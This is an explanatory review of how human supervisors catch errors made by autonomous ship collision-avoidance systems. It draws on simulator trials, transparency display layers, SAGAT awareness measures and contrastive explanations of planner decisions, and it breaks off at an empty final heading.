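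The students in that experiment followed 89 percent of the recommendations to turn right but only 63 percent of those to turn left. They had learned that a ship giving way should pass behind the other, and they seem to have preferred this rule to the aid's advice. They passed closer to the other ship when they rejected the aid's advice. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*, likewise found that people complied more readily with advice that fitted the rules, even when following the rules left less room between the ships. They also found that people's stated trust in the aid did not match how much they depended on it.

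Whether refusing a turn to port is a mistake depends on the standard. In these simulations, it was a mistake if it reduced the distance between the ships. At sea, the other ship's navigator expects people to follow the COLREGs, and an unexpected turn to port can be dangerous even if it is calculated to leave more distance between the ships.

This problem also affects a study of trainee remote operators. *A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) compares trainees' decisions in a simulator with those of an AI collision avoidance system in equivalent situations, and finds that they diverged. The comparison may help instructors choose which decisions to review. But a trainee who turns earlier than the AI may be more cautious or may have misjudged the situation. If the AI is wrong, a score based on divergence alone would penalise the trainee for making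 the kind of correction a supervisor is there to make.

### Bad proposals in a Norwegian fjord

A Norwegian simulator trial published in 2024 comes much closer to measuring corrections. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through eight scenarios, for a total of 56 runs. The researchers based the scenarios on real traffic from 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, where the fjord is three to four miles wide. They drew the ship's avoidance manoeuvres by hand in advance and made some dangerous or poor.

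Each run began with the officer away from the bridge. A notification called the officer in, and a chart showed the original route, with the ship's planned manoeuvre as a dotted red line. The ship waited one to two minutes, then carried out the manoeuvre if the officer did nothing. The researchers chose this wait as a compromise, because earlier warnings are less accurate.

Experts who could replay the scenarios decided independently whether each one required an intervention. The method excludes any scenario they disagree on. This avoids the difficulty with AIM's port turn but may also remove some of the hardest cases. In one of the eight scenarios, the container ship had to give way to a northbound ferry on its starboard side. The proposed manoeuvre took it behind the ferry, so the correct decision was not to intervene.

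The published counts show that half of the decisions, 28 of 56, concerned proposals that needed an intervention. The officers made equal numbers of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. There must have been at least seven of each:

- One officer intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, including all four that required it. Three of those interventions were therefore needless.
- In one scenario, five of the seven officers intervened needlessly. The first officer may have been one of them, but his or her other two needless interventions bring the total to at least seven.

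The officers stopped at most 21 of the 28 bad proposals (75 percent) in time and left at most 75 percent of the good ones alone. They differed greatly. One officer intervened only twice, and so missed at least two of the four bad proposals. In one scenario, however, all seven correctly intervened. These rates are very uncertain because they come from only seven officers and four bad manoeuvres, and a different choice of scenarios could easily change them.

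The five needless interventions in one scenario show why wrong rejections matter. A ferry that was supposed to stand on had instead given way to a larger cruise ship, which made the traffic harder to interpret. Two of the officers who needlessly took over then brought their ship into a close-quarters situation. In interviews afterwards, they were unaware of this and thought they had done well.

Some wrong rejections were less serious than the score indicates. Several officers said they intervened because they wanted to make the manoeuvre immediately. They may have agreed with the proposal and objected only to the delay, but the score does not distinguish them from officers who thought the proposal was wrong. A "do this now" button would let officers act early without taking over the steering, and would let researchers tell the two groups apart.

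#### What it shows about automation bias

The officer who intervened only twice may have relied too much on the system, but the trial can't establish this. To show automation bias, researchers would have to compare how often navigators choose a bad manoeuvre when a machine proposes it with how often they choose it on their own. The Storfjorden trial included bad proposals but no runs without a proposal, while the Wärtsilä trial included runs without advice but no planted errors. A trial that combined the two designs would allow this comparison.

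### What such a trial can test before a ship sails

The main strength of the Norwegian method is that every officer faces the same traffic and the same proposed manoeuvre until they intervene. When people steer from the start, their decisions change the situation within minutes and become hard to compare.

A company could use this kind of trial to compare two screen designs before installing either. The officers in the trial saw only the planned route, not which ships the system had taken into account. The researchers suggest leaving a ship out of the system's calculations, showing half of the officers which ships it has included, and comparing how many in each half reject the resulting bad manoeuvre. This would test how officers respond to an error in detection, whereas the trial tested only bad manoeuvres. The researchers also suggest varying the waiting time. Some officers intervened very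 quickly, one after 15 seconds.

The method also works with real navigation software instead of hand-drawn manoeuvres, if the simulator's sensor data is realistic enough. The researchers think such user tests can support a system's approval but should not be sufficient for it. Asking officers how well they understand the system's reasoning would not be an adequate substitute for the tests, because their answers had no clear relationship with how often they made the right decision.

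The number of bad proposals limits what a test can prove. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that officers wrongly accept fewer than 10 percent of bad proposals. Even if the officers make no mistakes, the test needs 29 independent decisions about bad proposals, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The trial had 28, so even a perfect result would have fallen slightly short. Showing a rate below 1 percent would take 299 decisions without a mistake. Decisions by the same person or about the same scenario are not fully independent, so the test would actually need more.

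### When bad proposals are rare

Half of the proposals in the Norwegian trial needed an intervention. A system with that error rate would never get permission to steer a ship, and officers who expect frequent errors probably look harder for them. The rarity of errors also affects which of a supervisor's mistakes matter most. The table assumes that 1 percent of 10,000 proposals are bad. It compares a supervisor who accepts every proposal with one who judges both good and bad proposals correctly 75 percent of the time, the highest rate compatible with the trial's results.

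| | Accepts everything | Judges 75% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals accepted | 100 | 25 |
| Good proposals rejected | 0 | 2,475 |
| Agreement with the machine | 100% | 74.5% |
| Correct decisions | 99% | 75% |

The supervisor who never checks anything scores higher on both agreement and correct decisions, but prevents no accidents. The other supervisor stops 75 bad manoeuvres but also intervenes needlessly 2,475 times. If more than about 3 percent of those needless interventions created a danger as serious as the ones prevented, the ship would be safer without this supervisor.

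Real supervisors would probably reject far fewer good proposals than this, since the trial used difficult traffic and most encounters at sea are simpler. The example still shows why a test has to report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. It also has to record what happens after a supervisor takes over from a sound plan, because the intervention may be harmless or may lead to a near miss.

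### Other experiments with planted faults

The Storfjorden trial appears to be the only published trial that gave trained navigators deliberately bad manoeuvres and counted both kinds of mistake. Other maritime experiments have planted different faults.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which 98 Australian students identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope. The automated advice about a ship's type or heading was wrong for half of the 96 images, as it was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. A test of manoeuvres could usefully copy this pattern, because the machine fails where the person also finds it hard to see, and supervisors who do well in clear weather may be of little help in fog.

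Researchers have also planted faults in autopilots. *Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations* tested whether deck officer cadets recognised an emergency that developed after an autopilot failed. In a later experiment, 14 qualified officers and 14 cadets each kept watch alone in a simulator while working through quizzes and a logbook. The ship's gyrocompass began to drift, so the ship turned slowly while the display still showed a heading of 000 degrees. Participants could detect the turn from the clicking of the magnetic compass or the clouds moving across the view, and an alarm sounded once the ship was 20 degrees off its heading.

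Such experiments test whether people notice a fault when the machine proposes nothing, as the officers of the Royal Majesty had to. They resemble an ordinary quiet watch more closely than the Norwegian trial does, because no notification alerts the supervisor when to pay attention. In the gyrocompass experiment, anyone who never noticed the fault was given a time of 660 seconds, the interval from the start of the fault to the end of the exercise. An average that includes these times doesn't separate people who were slow to notice the fault from those who never did.

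### What seafarers expect of themselves

Opinion surveys can show whether seafarers want advice from a machine. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed students and alumni of the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. People who disliked the technology may have been more likely to drop out.

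Respondents looked at still images of two encounters, one clear and one ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. They first wrote down what they would do, then saw the same images with a recommendation from a "maritime assistant" and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The recommendation was always correct.

Trust was moderate and almost identical in the two encounters, and it didn't differ significantly with age or experience at sea. Respondents generally disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. Their own decisions had mostly been right, so correct advice gave them little reason to change, and their answers don't necessarily show independence. In their comments, some worried about faulty sensors and false satellite positions, and one feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself".

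The survey included no bad recommendations, so it provides no evidence about how many respondents would have rejected one. Since the respondents had already recorded their own decisions, Jirak and colleagues could have gathered some by making just one recommendation wrong and counting how many people abandoned a correct plan to follow it.

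## Displays that show what the system sees and plans

The officers in the Storfjorden trial saw their ship's planned manoeuvre but not which ships the system had taken into account. If the software had missed a ferry, they could have found out only by noticing that the manoeuvre made no sense. A more transparent display would also mark the ships the system has detected and show its estimate of the risk from each. To learn why the system chose one manoeuvre over another, officers would still need an explanation.

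Such displays might help supervisors catch errors, but most experiments with them have measured how well people understand the system.

### Building the display backwards

Research for the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators, which produced a list of what a supervisor needs to know. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor, while a few isolated facts would not make the system's behaviour understandable. They therefore sort the information by the stages of the system's work: acquiring data, analysing it, selecting a manoeuvre and carrying it out.

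Their simplest display starts with the selected manoeuvre, because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. The second display adds the analysis behind that manoeuvre, and the third also adds the input data. The earlier crossing encounter shows how the three differ. Own ship is heading north at 12 knots, another ship is approaching from starboard at the same speed, and they are on course to collide in 20 minutes.

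The simplest display shows own ship's planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each. The letters "GW" mean the system intends to give way, and a panel lists the current and next actions. In the researchers' illustration, the system is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. In the crossing encounter, a turn that size would leave only 0.6 miles between the ships, compared with 1.5 miles for a 30-degree turn. A navigator could see from this display alone that the turn is rather small.

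The next display adds the system's analysis. The ship with the highest risk is red, and any other ship that matters during the manoeuvre is orange. Short labels give each ship's type and the kind of encounter, such as head-on. An indicator around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre within the next six minutes. A supervisor could notice here that the system has misread the encounter or failed to colour a ship that clearly matters.

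The fullest display puts a green circle around every object the system has detected and adds a table of sensor statuses. If the screen also shows the raw radar picture, an echo without a circle is one the system has not detected.

The table applies the scheme to five invented faults. It lists what a supervisor could see, which is more than supervisors would necessarily notice.

| Fault | Planned manoeuvre | Analysis added | Input data added |
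|---|---|---|---|
| System mistakes the crossing ship for one that is overtaking | Straight track, no "GW" | Wrong encounter label | Nothing more |
| System mistakes a trawler to port for an ordinary motor vessel and expects it to give way | No clear sign | Wrong ship type | Nothing more |
| Radar has failed and the system relies on AIS | No sign | No sign | Sensor status |
| Tracked position of the crossing ship is half a mile too far north | Turn looks small | Nothing more | Circle lies half a mile from the radar echo |
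| System has not detected a kayak ahead | No sign | No sign | No sign, unless a raw picture shows it |

The fourth fault is the position error from the earlier example. The system calculates that a 12-degree turn will leave about a mile between the ships, but it will leave only 0.6 miles. Everything on the first two displays is consistent with this mistake. The gap between the circle and the echo would be fairly easy to see on a radar set to a range of six miles, where half a mile is a twelfth of the distance from the centre of the screen to its edge. But the gap disappears if the software replaces the raw echoes with symbols.

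Sensor faults appear only on the most detailed version of the display, so a supervisor who looks only at the planned manoeuvre will miss them. Even on that version, a supervisor could easily overlook a status table in the corner, as the crew of the Royal Majesty overlooked the warning letters on their GPS screen. It would be safer to show a failed sensor on every version, next to the planned track that depends on it.

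The scheme also has no separate layer for carrying out the manoeuvre, because van de Merwe and colleagues consider that this stage involves no information processing. This stage can still fail, as when the Manawanui's autopilot kept the ship from turning. A display of intentions would not directly show such a fault, although a supervisor could infer it by comparing the planned track with the ship's movement. Showing the ordered and actual headings side by side would make this quicker.

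### How SAGAT measures awareness

Many researchers who test these displays measure what a supervisor knows about the situation with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. They stop the simulator at a moment the participant can't predict, blank the screens, and ask questions that the participant answers from memory. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

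The questions cover the three parts of situation awareness. In the crossing encounter, researchers might ask for the position of the nearest ship to starboard (perception), which ship has to give way (understanding), and how close the two ships will pass (foresight). They score each part by the share of correct answers, so they can find out, for example, that a display helps people locate other ships but not predict where they will go.

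Researchers already use SAGAT in ship simulators. *Bridging the gap* (Bury, Khalique and Kaminski, 2024) describes 18 months of trials at Liverpool John Moores University that compared ways of assessing cadets and junior officers and found SAGAT the most effective. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used it several times during simulated voyages in the Baltic to compare helmsmen under low and high workload (*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*).

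SAGAT's main advantage is that participants don't rate their own awareness, as they do in another common method, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments from several industries. In one that used both methods, transparency improved the SAGAT scores but not the SART scores. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

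SAGAT has drawbacks too. Stopping the simulation interrupts the task, and after a few stops participants may start memorising whatever they expect to be asked about next. In studies of supervision, how the researchers determine the correct answers matters even more. Suppose the display in the crossing encounter predicts that the ships will pass 0.35 miles apart when they are actually going to collide. A participant who answers "0.35 miles" has read the screen correctly, and will be marked right if the researchers take the correct answers from the system's own data. For a high score to be evidence that someone would catch errors, the display must have been wrong at the time and the researchers must have scored the answers against the true situation.

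### Two experiments with navigators

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested their transparency layers on 34 navigators, who had to interpret what a collision and grounding avoidance system showed them in 16 traffic situations. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data, and the traffic had two levels of complexity. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and how long participants took to understand what the system had decided and planned.

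Van de Merwe and colleagues had developed situations as groundwork for this experiment, and they treated a situation as complex when obstacles restricted own ship's choice of manoeuvre. A navigator drew up 70 situations, and two other navigators checked them for realism in a workshop. Own ship was never on a collision course with more than one vessel at a time, and none of the situations included bad weather or technical failures.

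Greater transparency improved situation awareness without increasing workload. Complex traffic worsened every result except participants' understanding of the system's reasoning, which was as good as in simple traffic when the display showed more. This is encouraging because supervisors most need to follow what the system is doing when traffic is complex.

But participants took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning. How much this matters depends on the time available. An extra ten seconds of reading, for example, would hardly matter to a supervisor with 20 minutes before a collision, but it would use up half of the short window in the NTNU ferry experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying transparency where time is critical.

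The experiment measured how well and how quickly navigators understood the system, but not whether they would have stopped a bad manoeuvre. A navigator who understands the system's reasoning is better able to find a flaw in it, but may also be persuaded by it.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested a different set of layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of how the system works. The researchers measured situation awareness with SAGAT and asked participants how satisfied they were with the display.

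Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next. In an earlier talk, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (2024), Madsen had also named the system's projection as the most important element. However, the layers did not improve all three parts of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

Navigators understandably prefer projections, since a supervisor mainly wants to know whether the ships will pass safely. However, a projection carries over every error from the earlier processing steps. In the crossing encounter with the half-mile error, it would show a comfortable pass of about a mile. Projections may therefore be a poor place to look for detection and tracking errors, and a designer who kept only the most popular layers would remove the ones that could reveal those errors.

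### Does showing more help people catch errors?

The best evidence that transparent displays help people correct a machine's errors comes from outside shipping. In some of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, participants had to judge a machine's proposals, such as plans for using military drones or ways to keep aircraft apart. Three of these experiments found that people with a more transparent display accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones. Others found no difference in accuracy, but none found that transparency made it worse. These results come closer to measuring corrections than awareness scores do.

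It is less clear that they apply to ships. None of the 17 experiments was about ship navigation, and about half came from military research. Twelve used students or other people without professional experience of the task. A student judging a drone plan may have little besides the display to rely on. A navigator may recognise a bad turn from the planned track alone, and so gain less from the additional layers. But a navigator may also make better use of details that a student would not understand.

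Only two of the reviewed experiments found that showing more information increased participants' reported workload, which suggests that clutter was not a serious problem. In one of those two, people seem to have found the extra text tiring to read. Several others found that transparency reduced workload, perhaps because people no longer had to work out what the machine was doing. The navigators in the 2024 experiment reported no extra workload. However, these experiments used carefully designed displays in fairly short sessions, and a commercial bridge with screens from several manufacturers may be much more cluttered. A correct warning can be missed on a confusing screen, as happened with the Ovit's route-check page.

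The evidence on speed is mixed. Among the experiments in which people judged proposals, transparency sped up responses in two, slowed them in one, and made no difference in another. Some information probably saves time because people would otherwise have to look for it, while other information takes time to read. For urgent decisions, it seems better to start with the simplest display and provide the analysis on request.

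In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments on nuclear control room displays. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing to individual plant components, and licensed operators performed better. In the third, an automated agent carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed its activities, but the benefits disappeared. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators in that experiment detected fewer process deviations and checked less of the system's information. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, which they also had to monitor.

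Supervising an autonomous ship resembles the third experiment more than the first two. The supervisor has to watch both the system and the sea, and a detailed display of the system competes with the sea for attention. Putting the layers on the chart or radar picture that navigators already use might reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues propose an adaptive display that would estimate the operator's mental state and adjust what it shows and when. This might prevent overload, but the additional software could hide information when the operator needs it.

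Showing supervisors more could also make them too confident. A screen that neatly circles and labels every ship makes the system look competent, whether or not the labels are right. The passive tendency that Madsen and colleagues observed is consistent with overconfidence but does not establish it, because doing nothing is the correct response to a good manoeuvre. Madsen's talk lists refraining from intervention when necessary among the main points about such displays, and more passive officers would have made fewer of the needless interventions in the Storfjorden trial.

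Passivity is harmful if operators also let bad manoeuvres go ahead. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to show the same mix of sound and faulty plans to two groups with different displays, then count how often each group rejects a sound plan or accepts a faulty one. The faults should come from different stages of the system's processing, because a display may help people spot a misread encounter but not a false position. Leaving a ship out of the system's calculations, as the Storfjorden researchers suggested, would test one such fault.

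### The kayak that appears in no layer

All these layers depend on what the system has detected. A kayak usually carries no AIS, and its radar echo can easily disappear among the waves. If the software doesn't pick it up, the display gives it no circle or label, and the planned track may run straight over it. The indicator around own ship might even mark the kayak's position as safe to turn into. A supervisor could read every layer correctly and still wrongly believe the way is clear.

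The problem relates to two meanings of "transparency" that Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish. Seeing into a machine means observing its inner workings, while seeing through it means perceiving a remote place as if no machine were in between. Their review and displays are about seeing into the machine, but a supervisor who has to find the kayak needs to see through it to the water.

We can learn little from the experiments about how often supervisors would find such an object. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) drew on the same layers for a later display and tested it with four experienced officers. For simplicity, they assumed that the collision avoidance system had perfect information about the other vessels' positions, so the officers had no undetected vessel to find.

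The kind of independent view that would help depends on the stage at which the system missed the kayak. If the camera recorded it but the software failed to recognise it, the supervisor could find it in the live picture. That picture should be available without the software's markings, because boxes around the detected ships draw the eye away from everything else. A separate program that checks the camera images might also find it.

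If the camera was pointing elsewhere or had salt on its lens, more software will not help, and the supervisor needs another source of information. On a crewed ship, that can be the view from the bridge window. For remote operators, Zhang and colleagues describe small drones that could launch from the ship and scan the water ahead. They also mention a proposal by the European project AUTOSHIP to add sensors on shore, mainly to save money. Shore sensors could give a useful second view in a harbour or a narrow fjord, but not in the open sea.

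An independent view is useful only if somebody looks at it. *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System* describes an experiment in which chief officers dealt with a Dover Strait scenario in a bridge simulator, with and without a lookout beside them. With the lookout, they reacted significantly faster and scored higher on an index of performance. The experiment did not test whether they detected objects missing from the display, so it supports the value of a second observer only indirectly.

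A supervisor may have little time to spot a small craft on camera. Suppose a kayak becomes recognisable in the picture at 500 metres. A ship at 12 knots covers that distance in 81 seconds, and a large ship needs a good part of that time to begin turning. A supervisor who spends half a minute studying the system's analysis of a ferry may notice the kayak too late. This is a reason to give the camera view to a second person in waters where small craft are common, although that would reduce the labour owners hope to save by moving supervision ashore.

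## Explanations of why the system chose a manoeuvre

A display can show that a ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard without showing why the system chose 12 degrees over 30, or why it did not slow down instead. An explanation could help a supervisor catch a bad plan, since people can find fault with a reason more easily than with a line on a chart, but it could also persuade the supervisor to accept a bad plan.

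Someone who asks for an explanation usually has an alternative in mind. A navigator who asks why the ship is turning to starboard may want to know why it isn't turning to port. Jose and colleagues take this idea from research in the social sciences. Their explanations are contrastive, meaning they compare the proposed manoeuvre with one alternative and give only the proposal's main advantage. A supervisor who may have to act within minutes has no time to read about every factor in the decision.

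### How the system finds its reason

Jose and colleagues generate their explanations from a collision avoidance planner that Johansen and colleagues published in 2016. The planner simulates own ship along a set of trajectories, each of which adds a fixed change of course and speed to the autopilot's. It also predicts the movements of the other ships, then adds up seven penalties for each trajectory. One is for the risk of collision, two concern the COLREGs, two are for departing from the autopilot's course and speed, and two are for changing course and speed from the previous step.

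Let S be the traffic situation, τ a trajectory and f any one of the costs. The total cost φ of a trajectory is the sum of its costs, and the planner proposes the trajectory τ* for which that total is smallest:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

τ* = argmin φ(S, τ)

To explain the choice, the software compares τ* with an alternative, τ′. It first collects the costs on which the proposal does better:

F_exp = { f : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

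It then selects the cost with the largest saving. Every difference in this set is negative, so the largest saving is the smallest number:

f_exp = argmin [ f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′) ], for f in F_exp

The software makes two such comparisons, one with the original route and one with a different type of manoeuvre, such as a port turn or a reduction in speed. For the second, it uses the best-scoring trajectory of that type. Jose and colleagues picked the type by hand for each situation, choosing one that a seafarer would be likely to think of.

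The crossing encounter from earlier gives an example of the output. Own ship is heading north, and a ship to starboard is on course to collide with it in 20 minutes. The planner proposes a turn of 30 degrees to starboard. The costs in the table are invented, and some combine two of the planner's seven costs.

| Cost (invented numbers) | Proposal: 30° to starboard | Original course | Alternative: 30° to port |
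|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Departure from the route | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Change of course or speed | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 120 | 75 |

The proposed turn scores 90 lower than the original course on collision risk and 20 lower on COLREGs violations, so the software gives collision risk as the reason for the turn. A difference of 90 means nothing to a navigator, so the screen shows the passing distance instead, which is 1.5 miles with the turn and zero without it. The port turn would also leave 1.5 miles between the ships, but it would take own ship across the other's bow. The proposed turn scores lower than the port turn only on COLREGs violations, so the screen shows the number of the rule that the port turn would break.

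#### What the reason leaves out

The explanation leaves out the proposal's disadvantages. In the table, the starboard turn scores 25 worse than the original course on detour and steering, which hardly matters when the alternative is a collision. That difference could matter more in a close decision, where the supervisor might weigh the advantages and disadvantages differently from the system.

The stated reason also depends on how heavily the engineers weighted each cost. If they weighted breaking the COLREGs five times as heavily, the planner would still propose the starboard turn. But the reduction in that cost compared with the original course would rise from 20 to 100, and the screen would show a rule as the reason instead of the danger of collision. A navigator who doesn't know the weights could easily mistake the stated reason for the most important one in seamanship.

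The system's explanations can only cite factors that have a cost in the planner. None of the planner's seven costs covers water depth, and Jose and colleagues left grounding hazards out of their scenarios for simplicity. If this version steered a ship towards a shoal to avoid a ferry, its explanation would correctly report the distance from the ferry but would not mention the shoal.

When the software finds an advantage in its plan, that should also not reassure the operator. A plan with a lower total cost than the alternative must be lower on at least one of the individual costs, so the method finds an advantage for every plan that the planner prefers, including plans based on false data.

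### Four officers and 16 decisions

Jose and colleagues showed their display to four experienced officers who held, or had held, certificates for senior deck posts. The officers imagined that they were supervising a collision avoidance system on a ferry route in calm conditions. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots and far more manoeuvrable than a cargo ship. Each officer watched four videos of encounters and wrote down whether they would accept the proposed manoeuvre or decline it and take control. They could pause and rewind the videos, although the researchers reminded them that such decisions are urgent at sea.

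A supervisor needs to read an explanation before the ship acts. The software therefore simulated the coming minutes in five-second steps until the planner first departed from the autopilot's course or speed, then explained that future decision. This worked well in the study because the other vessels always moved in straight lines. At sea, another ship might turn in the meantime, and the supervisor would have spent time reading about a manoeuvre that the system no longer planned.

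All four officers accepted the first two proposals. Three declined the third, in which the boat met two vessels head-on, and one declined the fourth. Those who declined the third wanted to talk to the other vessels and then make a different manoeuvre, which would have broken one of the COLREGs. That manoeuvre seems to have been the alternative shown on the screen, so they had probably read that it broke a rule and preferred it anyway.

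The disagreement was sensible, since ships can settle an awkward encounter by radio, but the planner could neither call another ship nor include a call among its alternatives. The officers were weighing a track against a radio call, and the planner's explanation compared only two tracks, so better wording would not have resolved the disagreement.

The officer who accepted the third proposal appears to be the one who said that seeing the alternative helped with that decision. This is the study's clearest sign that an explanation influenced anyone, and the explanation made the officer more willing to accept. The researchers did not establish which proposals deserved acceptance, so it is unknown whether this was an improvement.

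#### Opinions about usefulness

The main results are ratings from 0 to 10. The officers generally found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or decline a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues had also asked whether explanations help officers make that decision better, and they say the question needs further work.

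The study could not have answered that question. Officers saw an explanation with every proposal they judged, so their decisions could not be compared with decisions made without one. The planner knew exactly where every vessel was, so there were no detection or tracking errors for officers to catch. The ratings are also probably somewhat generous, because people tend to like new things, as Jose and colleagues point out.

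The officers' answers to a question about reacting quickly suggested that explanations add to the supervisor's workload. The researchers attributed this to the extra reading, but they did not measure workload or reaction times directly. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the track alone made the manoeuvre clear. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships are involved. Both views are plausible, but the study can't show which effect would be larger on a real watch, because it had only four participants and they could pause the video.

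Ratings of explanations are hard to interpret even in larger samples. In the Antwerp survey, *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, 66 respondents answered eight questions about the assistant's explanations. Their answers did not vary together closely enough for the questions to measure a single quality, and a statistical analysis separated the questions into three groups. Respondents found the assistant's output easy to understand, but that did not mean they would follow it or find it useful.

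The best-supported benefit of explanations is that they improve understanding. *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust* (2025), Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf's review of self-driving car studies for lessons about ships, found a statistically significant effect on understanding in every case. Explanations also reduced anxiety in most cases, though not always significantly. However, passengers who are calm and understand the car are not necessarily better at noticing its errors, such as failing to detect a cyclist.

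### Collision risk as a number

Hitoshi Yoshioka and Hirotada Hashimoto developed an AI model that calculates a collision risk for every vessel in an area and uses these values to show the basis for its decisions and the purpose of its actions. They designed it for congested sea lanes, where a navigator may have to track many ships at once.

Risk values and contrastive explanations would help with different errors. If a list of risks gives a very low value, or none, for a ship on a steady bearing, the supervisor has a reason to look at that ship again. A contrastive explanation gives only the biggest advantage of the chosen manoeuvre, so it could easily leave that ship out. However, a supervisor can check a passing distance of 1.5 miles by radar, while a risk of, say, 0.7 is hard to check without knowing how the model calculates it.

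Osaka Metropolitan University's press release *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) describes no test with people, despite the strong claim in its headline. It quotes Hashimoto expressing a hope about the future, "I think we can earn the trust of maritime workers". To show that the model decreases human error, the researchers would have to count the errors people make with and without it. Until someone reports such a count, the headline is best read as a statement of the system's purpose.

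### A faithful explanation of a wrong decision

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports how the system reached its decision. Contrastive explanations tend to be faithful because the software takes them directly from the costs that the planner used. But a faithful explanation can still misdescribe the situation at sea.

Suppose the tracker again places the crossing ship half a mile too far north, and the system proposes a turn of only 12 degrees to starboard. The table compares the passing distances the system calculates with the true ones.

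| Manoeuvre | Distance calculated by the system (miles) | True distance (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original course | 0.35 | 0 |
| Turn 12° to starboard | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The first explanation on the screen would be that the turn increases the passing distance from 0.35 miles to one mile. If the second comparison were with the 30-degree turn, the stated advantage would probably be that the ship stays closer to its route. Both explanations match the system's calculations exactly, so an engineer who audited the software afterwards would find no fault in either.

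Without the explanations, a careful navigator might have wondered why the turn was only 12 degrees. The explanations give the reasons a good officer would give, that a mile is a reasonable distance and that a larger turn would take the ship further out of its way for little benefit. They make the small turn, which was the only clue visible on the simplest display, look reasonable.

Cabitza (2023) calls this danger the "white-box paradox". An explanation is itself a machine output, so it can be wrong like any other. When it is wrong, qualities that people look for in an explanation, such as clarity and reassurance, can make it more misleading. Designers therefore have reason to be wary of satisfaction ratings, because an explanation that persuades people of a bad plan might score well.

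Citing a rule may be especially persuasive. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace a decision back to the relevant COLREG, which would help a supervisor see which rule the system is applying. But if the system misidentifies the trawler in the earlier example as an ordinary motor vessel, it will cite the rule that requires own ship to hold its course. That rule would be correct for a motor vessel, but own ship has to keep clear of the trawler. When Jirak and colleagues grouped the comments from their survey, they noted that agreement with the COLREGs makes rule-based advice more credible, but that wrong input can still make it wrong.

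If the system misses a kayak altogether, the kayak adds nothing to the cost of any trajectory. Comparing trajectories therefore cannot reveal it, whichever alternative the supervisor asks about.

### Using the reason to check the system

However, a stated reason gives the supervisor something specific to test, whereas a track shown without a reason gives only a general impression. In the example, the explanation includes the claim that the ships would pass 0.35 miles apart on the original course, and a steady compass bearing taken from the window would show that this is false.

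Radar is a quicker check if the error comes from the AIS position and the screen still shows the raw echo. The system places the other ship 6.0 miles away, while the radar echo is 5.7 miles away. The remaining 20 minutes are enough to measure the difference and still make a large turn.

For the trawler, the supervisor can look for the signals that the COLREGs require. At night, a trawling vessel shows a green light above a white one. If the explanation named the other ship as a motor vessel, the supervisor would know to check for these signals, provided that the ship is close enough to see or the camera is good enough.

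A supervisor has to check the explanation against a different source from the one that produced the error. Reading the passing distance in the explanation and confirming it on the traffic display may just be reading the same number twice. The officers of the Royal Majesty did much the same when they compared GPS positions with a map that used the same GPS. It would help if the explanation included the source of its data, for example that the position came from AIS and that the radar echo was half a mile from it.

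The wording of an explanation also affects whether the supervisor can discover an error. "Turning to avoid a ship to starboard" would be true in the example whether or not the tracker had the right position, so it would not reveal the error. "Turning to pass one mile from a ship now six miles away" contains two distances that could turn out to be wrong. Specific explanations take longer to read, but they can make mistakes in what the system has perceived easier to notice.

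#### Evidence from other tasks

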